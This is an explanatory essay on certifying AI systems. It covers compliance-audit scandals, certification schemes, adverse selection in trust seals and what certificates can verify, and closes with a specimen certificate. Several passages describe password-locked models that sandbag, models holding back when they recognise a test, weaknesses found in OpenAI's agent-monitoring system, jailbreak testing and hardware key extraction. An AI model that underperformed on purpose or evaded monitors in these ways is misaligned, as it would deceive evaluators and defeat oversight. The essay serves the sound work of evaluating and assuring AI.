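A compliance report is worth little if the auditor did not do the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling such reports (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve automated the preparation of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover information security management. DeepDelver alleged that Delve invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and told clients they were fully compliant although it had skipped major requirements. DeepDelver also alleged that the auditors approved the reports without proper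 checks.

The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. The same trade blog reported package prices as low as $6,000 to $15,000, well below what established auditors charge. Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

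Templates could explain why hundreds of reports share the same wording, but not test results filled in before an auditor did the tests, which is the more serious accusation. The accuser is anonymous and the allegations remain disputed, but they are specific enough to take seriously, as the accounting commentator Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*.

If the allegations are true, Delve's clients gave their customers baseless assurances, perhaps without knowing it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on the reports. The auditors are among the accused, unlike in the PIP case, where the manufacturer deceived its auditors. A buyer would therefore need to check who the auditors were and what they tested.

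### Schemes that also test the product

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the start-up AIUC, combines an audit with technical tests. According to Schellman, the first audit firm in the scheme, AIUC's staff first help the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to see whether it invents facts, obeys hidden instructions, leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful output. Finally, Schellman audits the evidence, without acting as a consultant. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1, in six areas. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor also reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs from actual use.

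AIUC tests agents after helping to fix them, so it has some incentive to find that the fixes worked. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids bodies that certify management systems from offering their clients this kind of help. AIUC also accredits its own auditors. According to Schellman's announcement of the partnership, its accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, is for ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC has investors who expect the scheme to grow. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million from backers including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Insurance for certified agents goes through the Lloyd's of London market, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC co-founder and a Schellman partner. If insurers there cover most of the losses, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to check the tests.

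The podcast's summary also says that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't. By the rule of three, an agent that passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail about once in 1,000 similar attempts. If the scheme allows some failures, a buyer needs to know how many and of what kind.

A company can hold all these documents at once. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. In the press release, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, praised the rigour of the testing. Her firm earns money from AIUC-1 audits, so her praise is weak evidence of the scheme's quality.

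In October 2026 BSI launched three schemes of its own, covering biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model scheme tests a model that a company has adapted for its own use. BSI's description of the scheme, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, says that BSI measures the model's performance and outputs against defined criteria to help the company demonstrate that its system is fit for purpose. The description sets no interval for repeating the tests. It advertises BSI's three accreditations, but these are for certifying organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 and do not cover its tests of language models.

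An older BSI service checks the scores that clients claim for models that do tasks such as classifying images, but what BSI can verify depends on what the client supplies. The client sends BSI its data, its model and the claimed scores. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati explain that the client may instead send a spreadsheet of predictions the model has already made. BSI can then recalculate the scores, but it cannot confirm from the spreadsheet that the product on sale made those predictions.

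According to the webinar, the service is meant to assure customers in order to "accelerate sales and adoption". BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) states that a client's models are "performing as reported", and that this lets users trust the safety and security of the client's products. The second claim does not follow from the first. If a company reports that its model misses one pedestrian in five, and BSI confirms the figure, the model is performing as reported but is still dangerous.

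BSI's biometrics scheme offers the outside assessment that biometric systems need under the AI Act until the harmonised standards exist (BSI, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*). In March, the Dutch accreditation council gave BSI temporary accreditation for this work (BSI, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, BSI had told potential clients in a webinar that any provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system in the EU would need a third-party assessment. That is wrong, because most providers will assess their own systems, and it makes BSI's services seem more necessary than they are.

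| Scheme | What the assessor examines | How often | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Every year, with a full audit every three years | National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Security controls over a period | Usually every year, by custom | The accounting profession, through licences and peer review |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour | Audit every year, tests every quarter | AIUC |
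| BSI's language model assessment | The outputs of an adapted model | No stated interval | No stated accreditation for this test |
| BSI's biometrics assessment | Technical documents, quality system and evidence | Periodic audits, with certificates lasting at most four years | The Dutch accreditation council |

The German TÜV organisations plan to start a joint AI certification programme in 2027, after a pilot that included the Baden-Württemberg police (Hesse, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, 2026). Two certifiers can currently test the same chatbot against different criteria and both call it trustworthy. International guidance on how to design certification schemes is still a draft, and Germany's standards body took comments on it until 3 November (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026).

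### Do voluntary certificates attract the wrong companies?

A certificate helps a company less when customers already trust it, so a famous shop gains little from a badge on its website, while an unknown shop may gain a lot. If the certifier checks little, a dishonest shop can get the badge as easily as an honest one. The certificate then attracts applicants who are worse than average, which economists call adverse selection.

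In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using SiteAdvisor's automated tests for spam, spyware and other unwanted behaviour.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
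| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the opposite, with the seal on about 1.7 in 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 in 1,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

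TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since 2003 required a member to change anything. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier paid only when it issues a certificate has little reason to be strict. TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. By Edelman's measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members, including less popular sites, were. He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the comparison.

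In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. That may be true, and the seal may even have improved its members, but if applicants started out bad enough, they could improve and still be worse than average. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor tested for behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, but visitors who saw a seal of trust probably cared about spyware whether or not the rules covered it.

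Stricter checks can deter dishonest applicants. Suppose a seal costs £5,000, payable even if the application fails, and brings an unknown shop £20,000 in extra profit. Without real checks, every dishonest shop has a reason to apply. If the certifier catches nine in ten of them, a dishonest shop's expected extra profit falls to £2,000, less than the fee, so it will stay away. An honest shop still gains £15,000 after the fee. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. The numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The process was slow, and the organisation later closed the programme to new applicants.

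Some studies of management certificates have found better results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, complied better with air pollution law than uncertified ones, after adjusting for which facilities chose to seek certification. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters grew faster and were more likely to survive. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

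These results make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 certification improves how a company handles AI, since it involves the same kind of management system and regular outside audits. The benefit may be smaller for AI, because a developer often has to decide what to measure and how much harm to accept. To find out whether certification helps, researchers would need to compare the incident records of certified and uncertified developers, both before and after certification.

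## What an AI safety certificate could verify, claim by claim

A certificate for an AI system could cover anything from the identity of a file to the safety of a whole product. The seven claims below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

### The model in service is the tested model

A test result applies to the product on sale only if the product uses the model that was tested. Testers who reach a model over the internet see its answers but not the file that produced them. A provider could send some requests to a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that customers get the model it tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

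A hash is enough to identify an open-weight model. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. A certifier could print the hash of the weights on the certificate, and anyone with a copy of the model could compute the hash and compare. Separate hashes could cover the instructions, filters and tool settings, which also affect what a product does.

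Customers of a closed model have no file to check, but some processors can provide "attestation". The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a record of the software it has loaded. A customer who checks the signature is trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Attestation is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest developer with its own servers would have the access needed to try it.

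A cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. The provider sends a proof with each reply that the committed model produced it.
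3. The customer runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment.

In tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs was about 72 times slower per graphics processor than running the model normally. Few providers would accept that for every reply, but spot checks might be practical, since proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing cost. If a provider had secretly sent 5% of requests to a cheaper model, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. This assumes the provider can prove a reply after sending it, so it doesn't know in advance which replies the customer will check. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

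Testers also don't want developers to see their questions, and developers don't want testers to copy their models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on this problem in March. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software for computing across organisations that do not share their data. The agreement covers evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. If the work succeeds, a certifier could run secret questions on a secret model and tie the result to that model's hash.

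A claim about which model is running holds only until the model's files change. A buyer who can't establish this identity has no reason to apply any other test result to the model. The claim itself has little to do with safety, though, since a valid proof of identity can accompany a harmful answer.

### The system got a stated score under stated conditions

To check a claimed score, a certifier needs the version, the questions, the tools, the time limits, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the number of earlier attempts. The certifier can then repeat the test. The refund chatbot scored 93% on 40 customer messages, each repeated five times. If nothing has changed, a second test on the same messages should score within about three percentage points of 93% 19 times out of 20. A repeat score of 85% would suggest that the model or the settings had changed, or that the vendor had picked the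 best of several results.

A score remains a true record of a past test, but it becomes less useful when the vendor releases a new version or the questions leak. The certificate should therefore expire when the vendor replaces the tested version, and the certifier should replace some of the questions before testing the next version.

Buyers may read a score of 93% as the chance that the chatbot will do the right thing in their own shop. A certifier can't entirely prevent this, but it can choose the test questions itself, print the margin of error and the kind of message tested beside the score, and forbid the vendor to quote the score alone. Even a buyer who ignores these details learns more from the score than from an adjective like "trustworthy".

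### The developer followed its own safety policy

The largest AI developers publish policies on how they will test and protect their models as capabilities grow. Some of these commitments are easy to audit, such as a promise to run a test before releasing a model, which a certifier can check from dated records. It is much harder to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers stricter rules, as METR found at Anthropic.

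METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), donations fund it and it takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

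METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. On the main benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

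Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The public version of its August risk report stated that the speed-up from AI was still below a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed that figure. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

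If a certifier had been asked in August whether Anthropic had applied its policy correctly, the certifier might have had to decide whether a very uncertain estimate of 1.97 counted as less than two. Developers could make this decision easier by stating in the policy how they will measure the threshold and what they will do when the confidence interval includes it.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the omissions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power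 between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that wants compulsory testing, asked for the full report. Anthropic refused. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

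Ordinary certifiers also keep their evidence confidential, so secrecy alone does not make a certificate worthless. But an accreditation body can inspect an ordinary certifier's files, and no such body oversees METR. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a few people bound to secrecy. A parliamentary committee might leak, so a small panel of experts with security clearance could be a better choice. METR warned in 2025 that its review practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them, which is another reason to have someone else check the evidence.

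The claim is also weak because the developer writes the policy and can relax it. A certificate should specify the policy's version and date, and expire when the developer changes the policy.

### The weights are protected against a stated class of attacker

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. "Secure" means little unless the certificate names the thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources:

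| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional hacker | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

A certifier would need a list of every copy of the weights and of everyone who can reach them. It would also hire a team with the resources of the stated class of attacker to try to steal the weights. Some defences are easy to measure, such as a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. If the developer's network lets out no more than 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 100 days to copy the whole model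 over that network, which gives the security staff time to notice.

Certifiers can't test the claim for the strongest attackers, because no certifier can hire 1,000 people for several years. A developer might also fail to notice a theft. Certifiers can run realistic tests for the lower classes of attacker, and a certificate that covers only attackers up to the level of crime syndicates is still useful, because a government would learn from it that a foreign intelligence agency could probably get in.

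This claim should expire quickly because a new data centre, a newly discovered software flaw or progress in AI can undermine it. Better hacking models let a small group carry out attacks that used to take a large one. Withdrawing the certificate after a theft would warn customers but would not recover the weights.

### The safeguards withstood a stated amount of expert attack

Safe makers already sell products with this kind of certificate. Underwriters Laboratories rates a safe TL-30 if its testers, using ordinary hand and power tools, fail to get through the door in 30 minutes of working time. The rating doesn't imply that the safe is impossible to open, but a jeweller can use it to decide how soon a guard has to arrive.

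An AI certificate could state that eight experts with the same access as a paying customer each spent 50 hours attacking version 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. The test conditions matter as much as the hours, because testers who can see the safeguards' design will usually find a weakness sooner. The certifier should also record whether the developer was monitoring the testers' accounts and could have banned them.

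If the chance of success is the same in each hour, then by the rule of three, 400 hours without a success are compatible with one success every 133 hours. At that rate, a thousand people of the same skill who each tried for an hour would have seven or eight successes on average.

A rating in hours is still useful if the developer can respond. When an attack takes days of suspicious requests, monitoring may catch it, and the developer can repair a weakness it knows about. Tests by CAISI and Britain's AISI led OpenAI and Anthropic to make security improvements. A repair changes the product, however, so the testers have to repeat their attacks on the new version. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its own AI agents, and they found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working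 systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this, so a certificate could have covered the search but not the repair.

The certifier should suspend a certificate of this kind when somebody publishes an attack that works, and restore it only after a new test.

### A dangerous capability is absent

A model that writes a working attack on a browser even once has the ability, but 50 failures could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers haven't found a way to bring it out. That second possibility is why elicitation matters so much for this claim.

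Suppose a model solves none of 50 hacking tasks when it gets one attempt at each and no tools. Testers then give it a command line, and it solves two. With 20 attempts at each task, it solves seven. After they train it on a few dozen worked solutions, it solves 15. Only this last step changes the model's weights, yet the first result would have supported a certificate that the model lacked hacking ability. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that solves a task once in 50 attempts on average has a 98% chance of failing a single attempt, and testers would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

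A model may also hold back because it recognises the test. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. They found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability. A certifier therefore has good reason to ask for permission to train the model, which goes well beyond a customer's access. But the ability may be easier to restore in models deliberately trained to hide it than in a model that has learned to underperform by itself.

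The certifier also has to explain why failing the tests implies failing at the real thing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A better version would contain these steps:

1. A novel cyber-attack requires certain skills, such as finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it.
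2. The test tasks require the same skills but are easier than a real attack.
3. The testers had at least the tools, time and training data that a likely attacker would have.
4. The model failed the tasks anyway.

Each step can be wrong, and a reader who sees them written out can dispute them one by one.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a claim of absence: it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic's report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports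 that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Experience in use can therefore help to show absence, but only once the model is in use.

Certifiers could certify the search for an ability rather than its absence. For example, a certificate could state that a team of six spent three weeks with a version of the model that never refuses, trained it on 200 examples and could not get it to complete any of 30 tasks. That statement is true whether or not the model has the ability, and readers can judge for themselves how much effort an attacker would make. The certificate should expire when better tools or training methods appear, even if the model hasn't changed. It is weaker from the start for an open-weight model, because anyone can add the missing ability by training the model further.

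### The system is acceptably safe for one use

This claim needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method formally in 1965, and the builders of military aircraft and oil platforms later adopted it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why that evidence supports the claims.

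The top claim for the refund chatbot might be that version 5.1 is acceptably safe for handling refunds of up to £50 in one online shop, with staff on call for disputes. A short safety case could support it as follows:

| Hazard | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot pays false claims | The shop can't lose more than £2,000 a week | The payment software stops at £50 per refund and £2,000 per week, whatever the model writes | A review of the code, and 2,000 attempts to exceed the limits, all unsuccessful |
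| The chatbot refuses a valid claim | The customer gets a human decision within two days | Every refusal includes a link to the staff, who answer in order | Records from a month's trial |
| The chatbot reveals another customer's data | It can't read other customers' orders | The search tool returns only the orders of the person who has logged in | Attempts by testers to reach other accounts |
| Somebody changes the model | The case stays up to date | The vendor repeats the tests before each release, and the shop reads 200 conversations a month | Release records and the shop's reviews |

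The strongest claims in this case don't depend on the model behaving well. A dishonest customer may still persuade the chatbot that a manager has approved a refund, but ordinary code, which engineers know how to test, limits the loss. The shop still has to decide whether it can accept losing £2,000 in a bad week. British safety law often says a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner of the risk may stop adding precautions when their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

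A general model is harder because nobody can list all its uses or similarly limit the damage. Lee and colleagues add that some tasks have no agreed right answer, so the argument becomes that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody may ever have certified those people or that software. They want safety cases that update with each new test result, a validator to check them, and a registry to keep the old versions.

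Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed mostly argue, after development, that a model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer could similarly give evidence about the data it removed before training, the training methods it rejected and its plans for monitoring. The comparison is fair, but this evidence may show less about the safety of an AI model than of an aircraft, because AI developers often can't predict the effect of a change in the training data, whereas aircraft engineers can usually predict the effect of a thicker wing spar.

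A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case was based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. Greenblatt similarly objects that AI developers should gather evidence instead of building a case for a conclusion. Some researchers suggest adding a "risk case", in which another team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry considered that method and rejected it, though they do not show that it would fail for AI. Either way, an assessor with the power to reject the safety case seems necessary.

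A safety case can state in advance which changes it covers, as a change control plan does for a medical device. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines an argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic extended to future models within a defined scope. For the refund chatbot, the scope could include rewording its greetings but exclude new tools. The certificate should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if a change falls outside the scope or the shop finds a hazard the case did not list.

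### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For a few narrow properties, a proof can replace the search for failures. A well-known method for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. It builds a steadier classifier out of an existing one:

1. Take an image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
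2. Let the original classifier label the noisy image.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new noise, and answer with the most common label. Call its share of the votes p.

When there are two possible labels, no change to the image smaller than a distance R can alter the answer, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

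The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 99% of the cloud lies on one side of the boundary between the labels. The easiest boundary to cross is a flat one at a distance of 2.33σ. If an attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards this boundary, the share of the cloud on the original side falls to Φ(2.33 − d/σ). The share reaches 50%, where the vote can change, at d = 2.33σ, or 1.16. With any other boundary that gives the same p, the attacker has to move the image at least as far. In practice the tester estimates p from a sample of votes and uses a cautious lower limit in the formula, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

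A distance of 1.16 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only about 0.003, which is too little to see. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value there by 0.5 produces a distance of about 17, far outside the guarantee.

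The method also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, it will make the same mistake for every image within the radius. The harm depends on what the car does next, which the formula leaves out. The method suits language even less well. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and an attacker can change every word of a forbidden request without changing its meaning.

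Other kinds of proof have the same limit. FlashProve can establish which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply is harmful. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove properties of software, to be difficult to apply to large general-purpose networks, since engineers already find them hard to use on much simpler programs.

### A specimen certificate

The vendor, shop, certifier and results in this example are imaginary.

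| | Certificate RA-0417 |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Northgate Certification. The vendor paid a fixed fee, due whatever the result. |
| Object | Refund Agent 5.1, from Larkfield Software. Annex A lists the hashes of its weights, instructions, filters and tool settings. |
| Use | Refund requests in English from logged-in customers of Marlow Homewares, up to £50 each and £2,000 a week in total, with staff on call. |
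| Claim | On 1 March 2027, the agent met version 3 of Northgate's published criteria for this use. |
| Accuracy test | The agent handled 965 of 1,000 new messages correctly in one attempt (95% confidence interval 95.4% to 97.6%). The criteria require the whole interval to lie above 95%. |
| Payment test | Testers tried 2,000 times to exceed the payment limits. The software blocked every attempt. |
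| Attack test | Four experts with a customer's access spent 160 hours in total. They found one way to get false claims paid, and it still works. The weekly limit caps the loss. |
| Exclusions | Other shops, languages, tools and payment limits; attackers inside the vendor or the shop; theft of the weights; unequal treatment of groups of customers; other abilities of the underlying model. |
| Checks | Northgate compares the hashes every day and reads 200 random conversations a month, with customers' names removed. |
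| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or the first change outside the plan in Annex B, if that comes sooner. |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Northgate suspends the certificate within one working day if the hashes differ, a payment exceeds a limit or the vendor refuses access. It withdraws the certificate if the vendor has not corrected the fault in 14 days. |
| Public record | Northgate's website shows the current status and the full test report, without the questions. |

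Marlow Homewares can use the certificate to work out its largest weekly loss from false claims and to tell which changes would require a new assessment. A buyer may well still find the certificate disappointing, because it reports a working attack and covers one shop for six months.

The sentence "this AI is safe" would be too vague to use as the entry under "Claim". It doesn't specify a version, the AI's tools or a date, so Larkfield could replace the model the next day and the label would still look correct. It also gives no criteria for "safe", so Northgate's testers would not know which failures to look for or how many to accept, and they could not test for every possible harm to every possible user. If the shop later raised the limit to £500 and lost money, Larkfield could argue that the agent was still safe, the shop could argue that it never had been, and Northgate would have no written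 requirement for deciding whether to withdraw the certificate.
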